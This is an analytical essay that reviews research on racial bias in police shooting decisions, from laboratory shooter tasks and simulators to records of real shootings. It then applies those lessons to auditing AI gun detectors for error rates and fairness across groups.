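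The contrast in the criterion is weaker than it sounds. The Denver officers' bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and the racial gap did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.16). Players made errors on fewer than 5 percent of trials, so a couple of confusing pictures could noticeably change the criterion. Correll and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a 630-millisecond window, using 31 officers and 45 residents. The residents' criterion was −0.30 for Black targets and −0.19 for White ones, while the officers' was −0.07 and −0.12. Together with the average d′ values, these figures imply that residents shot roughly 35 percent of unarmed Black targets and 29 percent of unarmed White ones, compared with about 13 and 17 percent for officers. The difference between the groups was again borderline (p = 0.059), but it was in the same direction as in the first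 study, under a deadline that produces many more errors.

Studies of officers have had mixed results. Plant and Peruche tested 50 Florida officers in 2005 and found racial bias in their errors during the first 80 trials, but the bias faded in the last 80. The game showed objects on top of faces instead of showing men in streets, so it may have been less familiar to police.

Officers might do better because of their training, or because people who are good at such decisions join the police. Data from 39 recruits favor the training explanation. Before any weapons instruction, the recruits showed bias in both speed and criterion, as the residents did. But the researchers had not yet retested the recruits after training.

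In a direct test of practice, 58 students played two rounds on one day and two more 48 hours later. They set a lower criterion for Black targets in the first round, but this bias disappeared in the second. It returned at the start of the next session and disappeared again after another round. Their speed bias did not change. Fifteen minutes of practice can evidently remove the bias in decisions temporarily.

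Among the officers from 14 states, those who had done more simulated building searches, in which actors attack them with nonlethal weapons, had a higher d′. The correlation was only 0.20, and classroom, firing-range and video training showed no such correlation. The researchers examined many questionnaire items, so this result could easily be due to chance. Officers who served in larger cities, or reported more violent crime or more Black residents in their districts, showed more bias in speed but not in the criterion. Working in such places every day may strengthen officers' association between Black people and danger without changing their final decisions, at least when they are tested in a quiet room.

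### Mental load, fatigue and dangerous surroundings

Officers in a real encounter have other demands on their attention. *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot* (Singh, Axt and colleagues, 2020) tested whether practice still helps under such demands. Of the 122 students analyzed, 54 had practiced the game for 116 trials and 68 for only 16. All of them then played with a 630-millisecond response window while a recorded voice read out numbers. At low load they ignored the voice, at medium load they said whether each number was above or below five, and at high load they compared each number with the previous one.

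The table shows how much lower the average criterion was for Black targets than for White ones.

| Mental load | Little practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| High | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Practice removed the bias only when players could concentrate on the game. At high load, the practiced students shot 22 percent of unarmed Black men and 19 percent of unarmed White men, compared with 16 and 17 percent at low load. Singh and colleagues conclude that practice helps people exert control, which takes effort, but does not make unbiased decisions habitual.

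Some of the pattern comes from the less practiced students, whose bias was lower under load, though not significantly. The increase among practiced students only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The experiment also included no police officers, whose thousands of hours on the job may produce stronger habits than 116 trials. Still, officers who show no bias in a quiet test room could well show some amid radio chatter and a bystander's shouting.

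There is less evidence about fatigue. According to Singh and colleagues, only one earlier study, by Ma and colleagues in 2013, found that depriving people of mental resources increased their racial bias. In other studies, it made people less accurate but not more biased. Fatigue is important to study because many police shootings happen late at night, when officers may be tired, but a single study is limited evidence that it increases bias.

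Surroundings can also suggest danger. Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010), in *Dangerous enough*, had 55 students play once against ordinary backgrounds and once against dilapidated buildings, dumpsters and subway stations covered in graffiti. The students had 630 milliseconds to respond. A pilot test had found that people spotted objects about equally quickly in both sets of scenes.

Against ordinary backgrounds, the criterion was −0.11 for Black targets and 0.04 for White ones. Against threatening backgrounds, it was −0.10 and −0.06, and the racial difference was no longer significant. The bias shrank mostly because players became more inclined to shoot White men. Correll and colleagues argue that one sign of danger is enough to put people on the defensive, and that a second adds little. Equal error rates can therefore come from treating one group worse, so an auditor should check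 each group's error rate as well as the gap between them.

Later studies did not reproduce this result reliably. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports three experiments with the same kind of backgrounds. In the first, with 116 students, the racial bias in errors again appeared only with ordinary scenes, although the difference between the two settings was not quite significant. In the next two, with 38 and 108 students, the bias did not depend on the background. The last experiment deserves more weight because it had about twice as many participants as the original and gave each of them 320 trials instead of 160.

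### What officers know before they arrive

Players in the standard game know nothing about a man until he appears, but officers often know more. Johnson and colleagues estimated from the Guardian's database of police killings that dispatchers had given officers some information in 64 percent of cases. In 55 percent, the information covered whether the person was armed, and in 29 percent it covered the person's race.

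Their version of the game displayed a message for two seconds before each scene, such as "The suspect is a Black male". The stated race was always correct. On half of the trials, the message also described the man as armed, which was true 75 percent of the time. Players had 650 milliseconds to respond. The researchers removed scoring because officers felt it trivialized the decision. In a first study, 102 students and 51 officers played with these messages, and neither group showed racial bias in its decisions or in any part of the model.

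To test whether the messages were responsible, the researchers had 118 students play both with and without them. Without messages, the students shot 23 percent of unarmed Black men and 18 percent of unarmed White men. Race affected the students' drift rates (a combined difference of 0.36 across guns and harmless objects) but not their start point. With messages, the bias disappeared from both decisions and drift rates.

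The researchers also randomly assigned 100 officers to play with or without messages. Without messages, race did not affect the officers' drift rates, but their start point was 0.03 higher for Black targets. This is odd because players see a man's race and the object at the same time, so officers must have registered race first. Their decisions showed no significant racial bias in either condition. Johnson and colleagues attribute this partly to caution, because the officers' threshold separation was about 0.11 wider than the students', and a wider separation reduces the effect of the start point.

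That explanation seems too generous. For a start point *s*, the model gives this false alarm rate:

false alarm rate = (e^(2*vas*) − 1) ÷ (e^(2*va*) − 1)

With a drift of 1.6 and a separation of 1.00, raising the start point *s* from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 2.1 percentage points to the false alarm rate. Widening the separation to 1.10 reduces this increase only to 2.0 points. The officers shot unarmed Black men 1.8 points more often than unarmed White men, about what the shift in start point would predict. The study may have been too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

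It is also unclear whether knowing a man's race removed the students' bias. When the message gave only his race, he was armed 25 percent of the time, so "a Black male" also implied "probably unarmed". Either the two seconds' warning or the hint that the man was harmless might have helped the students control a stereotype. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for a test of race information alone. Other kinds of prior information can make bias worse. Chicago Booth's *Shoot, or Don’t Shoot?* describes an experiment in which people read a news story about armed robbers before playing. Those who read about Black robbers then set a lower criterion for Black targets, while those who read about White robbers showed no bias.

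The message that a man was armed had a much larger effect on errors than his race did.

| | Message said "armed" | Message gave race only |
|---|---|---|
| Students: unarmed men shot | 29% | 19% |
| Students: armed men missed | 19% | 33% |
| Officers: unarmed men shot | 22% | 13% |
| Officers: armed men missed | 15% | 25% |

For officers, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in both columns, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.14. The warning made them more willing to shoot but no better at recognizing guns. Relying on it was reasonable, since it was right three times out of four. If both errors were equally serious, the best criterion would have been about −0.6 after a warning and 0.6 without one, so the officers adjusted too little. But the adjustment they did make left them more likely to shoot unarmed men whom the message wrongly described as armed.

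In the model, a warning moved the start point toward "don't shoot" but moved the drift rate strongly toward "shoot". Several students and officers said they had tried to ignore the warnings. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people may have compensated at first for an unreliable message, then searched for a gun instead of trying to identify the object. They did not test this explanation.

False reports also reach officers in practice. The director of a 911 center told the researchers that callers sometimes invent a weapon to get a faster response. In November 2014, a Cleveland officer who had heard that a Black male was pointing a gun at people shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice had an airsoft pistol. The caller had said that the gun was "probably fake" and that its owner was "probably a juvenile", but the dispatcher did not pass this on. Johnson and colleagues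 propose that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and relay the answer. None of their experiments included a message with a stated level of confidence, so we don't yet know whether officers could use one in the second or so they have to decide.

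## From the laboratory to police shootings

In the shooting task, a player has to press a button to hold fire, whereas an officer holds fire by doing nothing. The officer has also usually watched and spoken to the person for a while, and can see how the person moves. Realistic simulators and records of actual shootings restore these details, but they also reintroduce differences between cases that the task's designers had tried to remove.

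### Patrol officers in a video simulator

James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, in the kind of simulator police departments use for training. The officers wore their uniforms, carried Glock pistols modified to fire infrared light, and stood three meters from a screen that showed life-size films of actors. Each officer heard a short briefing, for example about an abusive spouse in a house with weapons, then spoke to the people on the screen and tried to take control. At the end of the film, the suspect either pulled out a gun and began firing or pulled out something harmless, such as a phone.

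The officers saw six films a day on up to four days. Nobody mentioned race to them or to the laboratory staff.

| | Black suspects | White suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 1.32 s | 1.09 s |
| Films with an unarmed suspect | 274 | 387 |
| Unarmed suspects shot | 2 (0.7%) | 54 (14.0%) |

The officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects and far less likely to shoot unarmed ones, the opposite of the usual result of the shooting task, even though 96 percent of them associated Black faces with weapons on the Implicit Association Test. Their test scores did not predict their decisions in the simulator, but the officers shot only two unarmed Black suspects, so there were almost no errors against Black suspects to predict.

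James and colleagues describe the racial difference in shootings of unarmed suspects as a little over threefold, but their counts imply a much larger one. The odds of a shooting were 54 to 333 for White suspects and 2 to 272 for Black suspects, an odds ratio of 22. The natural logarithm of 22 is 3.09, so they probably reported the logarithm, which their type of regression produces, instead of the ratio.

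James and colleagues considered three explanations: that the films differed, that officers were trying to look unbiased, and that officers worry about the consequences of shooting a Black person. They favored the last. The criminologist David Klinger had interviewed more than 100 officers, one of whom recalled aiming at an armed Black man and thinking about how the news would report it. James and colleagues doubted that officers were trying to look unbiased, partly because a delay of a fifth of a second is too short for deliberate thought. But the suspects in their sample films were on screen for about half a minute, so an officer had time to decide to be careful before anyone drew anything.

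Researchers published a rejoinder in January 2017, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's page about James. The published details give several reasons for caution. Seventy-six of the 80 officers were White, and all came from one department. On the last two days, they saw twice as many White suspects as Black ones because the researchers had run short of films with Black suspects. A few very slow trials can also shift the average response time. The slowest response to an armed Black suspect took 9.44 seconds, and ten trials that slow would account for the whole racial gap.

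The films are the biggest problem. James and colleagues matched them for the suspect's demeanor, language, distance and movement, but the matches were not exact. In the two pairs they illustrate, the film with the Black suspect ran 7 and 11 seconds longer, which gave officers more time to assess him. An officer who came on all four days saw about seven films with an unarmed White suspect. If every officer saw the same seven, each film had about 55 showings, and one very misleading film could have produced all 54 errors. This is plausible, since more than 90 percent of players misjudged a single picture in the 2002 shooting task. The researchers found that errors mostly did not cluster by officer, but it is more important to check whether they clustered by film.

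### Behavior and race in a second simulator

*The Effects of Implicit Bias in Simulated Police-Public Interactions* (Gardner, Fallik and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler design with 115 university students, only two of whom had worked in law enforcement. Each student played an officer responding to a report of a suspicious person and saw one of four films, in which a Black or White actor either backed away or attacked with his bare hands. A mock pistol lay on a stool in front of the student.

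| Film | Students | Touched the gun | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black actor attacks | 15 | 53% | 1 |
| White actor attacks | 47 | 66% | 14 |
| Black actor complies | 28 | 11% | 0 |
| White actor complies | 25 | 24% | 0 |

No student shot an actor who complied. The actor's behavior clearly mattered most, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that behavior, not race, best explained the use of force. Their statistical model covers only touching the gun, because too few students fired to model shooting.

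The study is too small to show that race had no effect. Students who faced an attack were more than four times as likely to fire at the White actor, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time in groups this size. The groups are also so uneven that, if each film was equally likely, random assignment would produce such an imbalance less than once in a thousand tries. The actors also behaved differently. The White man approached with his hands in his hoodie pocket, while the Black man's hands were empty and visible. That difference alone might explain why students reached for the gun more often when they saw the White man.

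Neither actor had a weapon, so the study also provides little evidence about people mistaking a phone for a gun. It tested whether people respond to an attack and found that they do.

### The case against the laboratory tasks

Cesario, one of the researchers who ran the experiments on dispatch messages, makes the broadest criticism of the shooting task. *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?* (Cesario, 2022) argues that the task can show a racial bias that does not affect real decisions.

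The first criticism is that the game leaves out information officers have, such as why someone called them, whether the suspect has obeyed them so far, and how he is moving. Without it, players have little to go on except the object and the man's race. Bias in the game may disappear when players get the usual information, as it did for students who received dispatch messages.

Cesario also objects that researchers rarely compare the size of the bias with other causes of racial disparities in shootings. Most people whom police shoot are armed and pose a threat, and rates of violent crime differ between racial groups. If those differences determine how often police encounter members of each group in dangerous situations, they could contribute more to the disparities than a bias of a few milliseconds.

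The conditions that produce the bias may also be uncommon in police work. Players in the laboratory game are mostly untrained and learn a man's race only when they must decide whether to shoot, while an officer usually knows it long before that decision. When Cesario and a colleague reviewed 64 tests for racial bias among officers who played the standard game, about a quarter showed bias against Black targets and about 70 percent showed none. In simulator studies, about 5 percent of tests showed bias against Black suspects, and almost 40 percent showed bias against White suspects.

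These tallies favor his side, but they give a small, noisy study the same weight as a good one. They may also share the problem with the Spokane films. Cesario himself cites a simulator study in which the choice of film and the actor's behavior explained most of the variation in officers' decisions. If films matter that much, comparing a few films of Black suspects with a few of White suspects is risky, whatever the result.

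His estimate of how often officers mistake a harmless object for a weapon is less persuasive. He puts fatal shootings of this kind at about 30 a year and divides by more than 75 million contacts between police and the public, which gives an error rate below one in a million. But in nearly all of those contacts, nobody reached for anything and no officer considered shooting. The figure also leaves out people who were shot and survived. Nobody counts how often an officer faces someone with a wallet and considers firing, and we would need that count to know how often officers misjudge a wallet.

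The journal published 29 commentaries with the article. In *Missing context from experimental studies amplifies, rather than negates, racial bias*, Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio (2022) accept that the laboratory tasks leave out context. But they argue that this context includes biased institutions and policies, so restoring it is more likely to widen racial disparities than to remove them. Alison Ledgerwood and four colleagues argue that a small bias can grow large when it affects many decisions in a row. They add that people sometimes use extra information to justify a first impression instead of correcting it.

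Fiona White, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, objects that Cesario seems to accept the shooting task when trained officers show no bias on it but to criticize it when students do. She would improve the task, and notes that his own dispatch experiments did so. Morgan Weaving and Cordelia Fine argue that "bias" and "group differences" should not be separated as rival explanations, because earlier unequal treatment helps create the differences.

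Weaving and Fine also dispute Cesario's view that using knowledge about a group is simply good prediction. Even an accurate stereotype can cause unequal error rates between groups. If guns really are more common in one group, a judge who lowers his criterion for that group may make fewer errors overall, but he will mistake more of its harmless members for threats.

In *Reply to the commentaries*, Cesario (2022) answered that most of his critics had not addressed his main arguments. He did not have to defend policing as a whole, because he had conceded from the start that bias might enter earlier, for instance when officers choose whom to stop. Both sides can therefore accept that a Black man is more likely to be killed while reaching for his wallet, and still disagree about whether the officer's final decision about whether to shoot contributes to that disparity.

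In experiments on context, dispatch messages removed bias in students, but a news story about Black robbers increased it. These results do not support either side's general rule, so researchers have to test each kind of information separately.

### When guns are rare

Half the men in the standard game are armed. This lets researchers collect plenty of both kinds of trial quickly, but it teaches players to expect a gun every few seconds. When threats are rarer, a sensible judge demands more evidence before deciding that he sees one, which makes him more likely to miss a real one. In laboratory versions of airport baggage screening, people miss a much larger share of banned items when few bags contain them.

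D'Addario's (2018) master's thesis at the State University of New York at New Paltz, *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, applied this idea to the shooting task. He divided 112 students into three groups, for whom 25, 50 or 75 percent of the men they saw were armed. Each student made 576 decisions, with 700 milliseconds to respond and feedback after every one. He also put 12 faces, six Black and six White, on the same photographed body, which removed the differences in pose and clothing that complicated the original game.

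| | 25% armed | 50% armed | 75% armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed men missed | 17.0% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Unarmed men shot | 3.5% | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| d′ from these rates | 2.77 | 2.40 | 2.59 |
| c from these rates | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.46 |

Players who rarely saw guns made about a sixth as many false alarms as those who usually saw them, but were not much better at telling guns from phones. The criterion differed by almost 0.9 between these extremes, several times the difference race makes in most studies.

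D'Addario concludes that racial bias generally grew as guns became rarer. Players shot armed Black men 7 milliseconds faster than armed White men when half the men had guns, and 15 milliseconds faster when a quarter did. Players also failed to shoot armed White men more often than armed Black men, and this gap grew from 1.5 percentage points when 75 percent of the men were armed to 4.9 points when 25 percent were. But the gap for unarmed men shrank. Players shot unarmed Black men 5.4 points more often than unarmed White men when guns were common, and only 0.1 points more often when they were rare.

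Some of this follows from arithmetic, because the same difference in z values produces a larger gap in percentage points as error rates rise toward 50 percent. When 75 percent of targets were armed, the gap in misses corresponds to a difference of about 0.18 between the z values for Black and White targets. When 25 percent were armed, misses were four times as common, and the same difference would produce a gap of about 4.5 points. So the underlying bias in misses may have barely changed. The false alarms are harder to explain this way, because a constant difference in z predicts a gap of about 1.5 points when guns were rare, and almost none remained.

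This result is mildly reassuring about the error that killed Diallo, but it comes from one thesis with fewer than 40 students in each group. The thesis also doesn't show what happens when far fewer than a quarter of people are armed, or when the person deciding isn't told after each decision whether it was right.

It isn't obvious which base rate of guns an officer should assume. Guns are rare across all police contacts but common among people on whom officers have drawn a weapon after a report of a shooting. Training also pushes officers to expect the worst. An officer may therefore apply a criterion suited to one situation in another. The standard game cannot show how often this happens, because it fixes the share of armed targets at half.

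### Choosing a denominator

Records of real shootings involve officers facing real danger, but they may not settle the argument. The first difficulty is deciding what to divide the number of shootings by. In the hypothetical city below, police shoot 10 Black people and 20 White people over several years.

| Denominator | Black | White | Shootings per 1,000, Black / White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
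| Residents | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Police stops | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Arrests for violent crime | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10.0 / 13.3 | 0.75 |

The same 30 shootings can imply that police shoot Black people at twice the rate of White people, at the same rate, or at three-quarters of the rate, depending on what the shootings are divided by. Shootings per resident measure how heavily police shootings fall on a community, whatever the cause. Shootings per arrest are meant to compare people who put officers in similar danger, but they do so only if arrests track dangerous encounters equally well in both groups.

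Arrests are a particularly poor denominator for false alarms. A man who is holding a wallet and has committed no crime isn't in the arrest figures. If police often stop harmless Black people and sometimes shoot them by mistake, dividing by violent arrests will make those mistakes look like a response to crime. In 2019, Cesario and two colleagues adjusted for violent crime rates and argued that crime largely accounts for the overall racial disparity in police shootings. Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath reported in 2021 that racial disparities in shootings of unarmed people persist after an appropriate adjustment for those rates.

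Counts of real police killings can be just as misleading. Gardner and colleagues cite Washington Post figures showing that police killed 26 unarmed White people and 12 unarmed Black people in 2019, but the rate per resident was about twice as high for Black people. Some of the people counted as unarmed also posed a threat, including some who were driving at officers and one who was choking an officer whose Taser he had taken.

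### How police stops can hide bias

Dividing shootings by stops has the advantage of counting only people who met the police, but the comparison fails if police are quicker to stop one group.

Suppose 1,000 Black people and 1,000 White people behave in a seriously threatening way, and police stop all of them. Officers are biased and shoot 8 of the Black people but only 5 of the White people. Police also stop people for trivial reasons, 4,000 of them Black and 1,000 White, and shoot none of them. The figures per stop are then:

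Black: 8 ÷ 5,000 = 1.6 per 1,000 stops

White: 5 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5 per 1,000 stops

Officers are 60 percent more likely to shoot a Black person in the same dangerous situation, yet the records show them shooting Black people less often per stop, because unnecessary stops of Black people lower the rate. A researcher could correct for this by comparing only serious stops, but that would mean relying on the officers' own descriptions of what the person did.

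In one of the field's best-known findings, the economist Roland Fryer reported in 2016 that police were more likely to use lesser force, such as pushing or handcuffing, on Black people, but he found no racial difference in shootings. His data began with encounters that the police had recorded. If bias influenced which encounters took place, the lack of a racial difference in shootings among them is weak evidence that officers were unbiased when they fired. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo set out this problem formally in 2020.

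A 2019 paper by David Johnson, Cesario and three colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* contained a more basic error. They examined people killed by police and found that White officers were no more likely than other officers to have shot Black or Hispanic people. But data on deaths alone can show only the chance that a person killed by police was Black. Estimating the chance that police kill a Black person they encounter also requires knowing how many Black people they encountered. If a third of the people killed by White officers and a third of those killed by Black officers are Black, White officers may still be more likely to shoot a Black person they encounter, because they may encounter fewer Black people. Knox and Mummolo raised this objection, and Johnson and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2020 because others kept using it to support claims about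 bias that its data could not address.

Older records also conflict. James and colleagues cite a 2015 review of Philadelphia shootings, which found that officers who shot unarmed Black people were more likely to have mistaken an object or movement for a threat than officers who shot unarmed people of other races. This is probably the closest field evidence to the laboratory's false alarms. They also cite a 1978 study of New York in which 60 percent of the Black suspects whom police shot were carrying handguns, compared with 35 percent of the White suspects. This gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that officers shot Black people on weaker evidence, though it could also result from a difference in how often each group carried guns.

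### Evidence from people who survive

In *Are Police Racially Biased in the Decision to Shoot?* (2023), Clark, Cohen and colleagues avoid choosing a denominator by looking only at people whom police shot and measuring what share died. They reason that if officers shoot Black people in less dangerous situations than they shoot White people, a smaller share of the Black people shot should die, because people who are not attacking are more likely to survive.

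Researchers asked police in the 50 largest local jurisdictions in the United States for records of every police shooting. Most of the agencies that supplied data left out race, so the analysis covers eight jurisdictions from 2010 to 2017. Among people shot by police, Black people were significantly less likely to die than White people.

From this difference, Clark and colleagues estimate that at least 30 percent of the Black people would not have been shot had they been White. The calculation can be shown with invented death rates of 50 percent for White people and 35 percent for Black people:

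1. Divide the Black people whom police shot into those whom officers would also have shot if they were White, and an extra group shot only because they were Black.
2. Assume that those in the first group die at the White rate, 50 percent.
3. Assume that nobody in the extra group dies. This makes the extra group as small as possible.
4. To bring the overall death rate down to 35 percent, the first group must make up 35 ÷ 50, or 70 percent, of the total. The extra group is at least 30 percent.

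If some people in the extra group also die, the group must be larger than 30 percent, which is why the estimate is a minimum.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. Black and White people might differ in their chance of surviving for other reasons, such as the distance of the shots or how quickly an ambulance reaches a trauma center. Clark and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to be at least three times as strong as any factor they measured to eliminate their result. It would also have to lower Black death rates much more than Hispanic ones. That rules out many explanations, but it is reassuring only if the factors they measured were important, and the police supplied little information about how people behaved.

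Their theoretical model also assumes that people anticipate how officers will treat them and adjust how readily they escalate. Without this kind of assumption, the death rates could differ even if officers used one standard for everyone, because one group might include more cases in which the danger was well above any officer's threshold for shooting. People in a sudden, frightening encounter probably don't make such calculations, though many may have learned long before to be careful around the police.

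This is still the best field evidence here that race affects the decision to shoot, because it doesn't depend on how many people police stopped. It conflicts with the Spokane simulator results. Both could be right if officers in different places behave differently, or if officers are more careful when researchers are watching. Neither is strong enough to rule out the other.

### What an auditor should take from the dispute

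A test of an AI system can have every weakness described above. A gun detector may do well on staged clips in which half the people are armed, but then be used in a school corridor where almost nobody is. Before trusting a test, an auditor should write down how it differs from actual use in the frequency of threats, the information the system receives, the time it has, and the way people come to be screened. The auditor should then say whether each difference would raise or lower false alarms and misses in each group, and get another test if the answer is unclear.

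Software is easier to audit in some ways. Nobody can replay a real encounter with a different officer, but an auditor can run the same detector on thousands of clips, including footage from the cameras it will use, and check whether a few confusing scenes cause most of the errors. A check like this would have resolved much of the doubt about the Spokane result. A simple object detector also gives the same output whether or not anyone is watching. The people who review its alerts may act differently when watched, so a test that includes them should use unannounced cases where this is safe.

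He should also ask for raw counts, since a published ratio can be wrong by a factor of seven. The operator has to keep records of what the system screened, including a sample of footage that set off no alert. A log of only alerts is like a file of only the people police shot. The log can show what share of the alerts were wrong, but not how many harmless people passed the camera without setting off an alert, or how many guns the system missed.

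## First step: define the decision, the errors and the groups

Whether a gun detector has made an error depends on what its buyer wanted it to find. The dispute over Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County is partly about whether an alert about a replica weapon counts as false. An auditor who decides such questions after seeing the results can make almost any system look good or bad, so auditors should write down their answers before the first test.

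The table does this for two systems, of which the pistol exists only as a proposal. The times are examples.

| | School camera that alerts staff | Police pistol that can refuse to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is anyone in view holding a real gun? | Is the person in the line of fire about to hurt someone? |
| If the system judges "threat" | Staff look at the footage and may send police | The pistol fires |
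| If it judges "no threat" | Nothing happens | The trigger locks |
| Time allowed | 10 seconds for the alert, 30 for the review | A quarter of a second |
| Who a false alarm harms | A student whom police search or hold at gunpoint | A harmless person whom the officer has decided to shoot |
| Who a miss harms | Everyone near the gunman | The officer and anyone he is protecting |

For the pistol, a false alarm allows a wrongful shot, and a miss blocks a justified one. The time limit belongs in the definition because players in the shooting task made more errors, and often more unequal ones, when they had less time.

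The camera's decision about what a person is holding is easier to audit than a judgment about whether that person was about to hurt someone, because a tester knows what he put in an actor's hand. If the auditor relies on police reports to determine whether someone was a threat, a system that repeats a police mistake will be marked correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe this problem in courts, where arrests are used to measure crime even though police arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offenses.

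The auditor also has to choose whether to count false alarms per picture or per person. A camera that takes ten pictures a second will photograph a student 30 times in the three seconds he takes to walk past. Suppose the software raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of pictures of harmless people. The student's chance of setting one off could be as low as 0.1 percent, if the software gets either all of his pictures wrong or none, or as high as about 3 percent, if errors on different pictures are independent. A student on crutches who takes six seconds could face a risk of nearly 6 percent. The rate per picture is the same for both students, so only a count per person would show the difference.

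### Which groups to compare

Most research on shooting decisions compares Black and White men, but software can fail on other groups for reasons unrelated to human stereotypes. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examines AI that selects targets or advises soldiers on them. It lists gender, ethnicity, disability, age, socio-economic class, language and culture as possible sources of bias.

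Many of its examples involve behavior that software might mistake for hostility. A group of men may carry rifles because they are hunting or celebrating. A person with a sensory or intellectual disability may shout, or fail to respond to an order. A weapon that recognizes surrender only when someone raises both arms may attack people who surrender in another way. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, by SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo (2025), adds the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone is an enemy, in a place where migrant workers commonly use them.

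These examples show what could go wrong, but not how often it does, so an auditor should treat SIPRI's list as a set of guesses to test. SIPRI drew on published research, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but scarcer in military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that such discrimination is often difficult to detect.

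Targeting software can also fail to detect civilians. If it was trained on pictures without wheelchairs, it may overlook people who use them, and a commander may approve an attack that he would have rejected had he known they were there. This failure needs its own count, again by group, because a miss as defined here involves a real threat. The right groups to count can also change. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict.

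For a school camera, the auditor might start with race, gender, age, clothing and disability, and write down why each was chosen. A dark phone may stand out less against dark skin. Long coats, gloves and religious dress can hide part of an object. Small children carry toys, and a crutch is long, thin and often metal, so the camera might mistake either for a weapon. Who assigns people to groups also matters. If the worry is that the camera misreads dark skin, the auditor should record skin tone as it appears on camera rather than the race listed on a school form.

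Small groups need separate figures because they barely affect the average. Suppose 2 percent of students use a crutch, cane or wheelchair and have a false alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for everyone else. The overall rate of 0.118 percent looks fine, yet these students receive about 17 percent of the false alarms. An average can also hide high error rates for combinations such as Black boys in hooded sweatshirts. An auditor cannot test every combination, and if they test many, some will look bad by chance, so the report should distinguish groups chosen in advance from those noticed later.

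### Three standards and why they conflict

The auditor next has to say what should be equal across the groups:

- **False alarm rates.** Harmless members of each group are equally likely to set off an alert.
- **Miss rates.** Armed members of each group are equally likely to escape notice.
- **Precision.** Alerts about each group are equally likely to be right.

A system usually cannot meet all of these at once, though each sounds reasonable. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) recounts an analysis by the news organization ProPublica, which found that among defendants who were not rearrested, the score had marked 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of White defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a higher-risk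 label was about equally reliable for both races. The published rates also support the company's claim, since they imply a precision of about 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for White defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right. Suppose a share p of a group is armed. For each person screened, a detector produces on average p × hit rate hits and (1 − p) × false alarm rate false alarms, so:

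precision = (p × hit rate) ÷ [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

Solving this for the false alarm rate gives:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × hit rate

If two groups have the same precision and hit rate, their false alarm rates can differ only because of p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is armed. The group with the higher base rate must therefore have the higher false alarm rate.

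Take a detector with a hit rate of 90 percent and a precision of 50 percent in both groups. The second bracket is 1, so the false alarm rate is 0.9 times the odds:

Base rate of 2 percent: (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 1 × 0.90 = 1.84 percent

Base rate of 1 percent: (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × 1 × 0.90 = 0.91 percent

Counting 10,000 people from each group gives the same result. In the group with the higher base rate, 200 people are armed and the detector finds 180 of them. At 50 percent precision, it also raises 180 false alarms among the 9,800 unarmed people. In the other group, it finds 90 of the 100 armed people and raises 90 false alarms among the 9,900 unarmed people.

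The auditor can insist on any two kinds of equality, but the third then fails.

| What is equal | Hit rate, 2% / 1% base rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and misses | 90% / 90% | 1.84% / 0.91% | 50% / 50% |
| False alarms and misses | 90% / 90% | 0.91% / 0.91% | 67% / 50% |
| Precision and false alarms | 45% / 90% | 0.91% / 0.91% | 50% / 50% |

The last row is the worst option, because the detector misses more than half the guns in one group. Apart from trivial cases, the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the detector never raises a false alarm.

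Near-equality may be good enough in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes research on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying standards that cannot all hold exactly. But "close" is hard to define in threat detection. False alarm rates of 1.84 and 0.91 percent differ by less than one percentage point, but the first is about twice the second. A detector with these rates would pass if the limit were a gap of two percentage points, but fail if it were a ratio of 1.25. The auditor should set limits for both the gap and the ratio beforehand.

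### A standard for armed responses

When an alert can bring armed police, the main standard should be equal false alarm rates across groups, with miss rates reported beside them. For a student carrying a bag of chips, his group's false alarm rate is the best estimate of how likely the camera is to trigger a police response against him. He has no control over how many people of his race or age carry guns, and it is hard to see why that number should raise his risk.

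Precision is more useful to the people who respond. An officer who knows that half of all alerts are wrong has a reason to approach more carefully. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* argues that equal precision concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat that person. Precision is also hard to compare across groups in a school, because guns are so rare there that nobody knows the base rates well.

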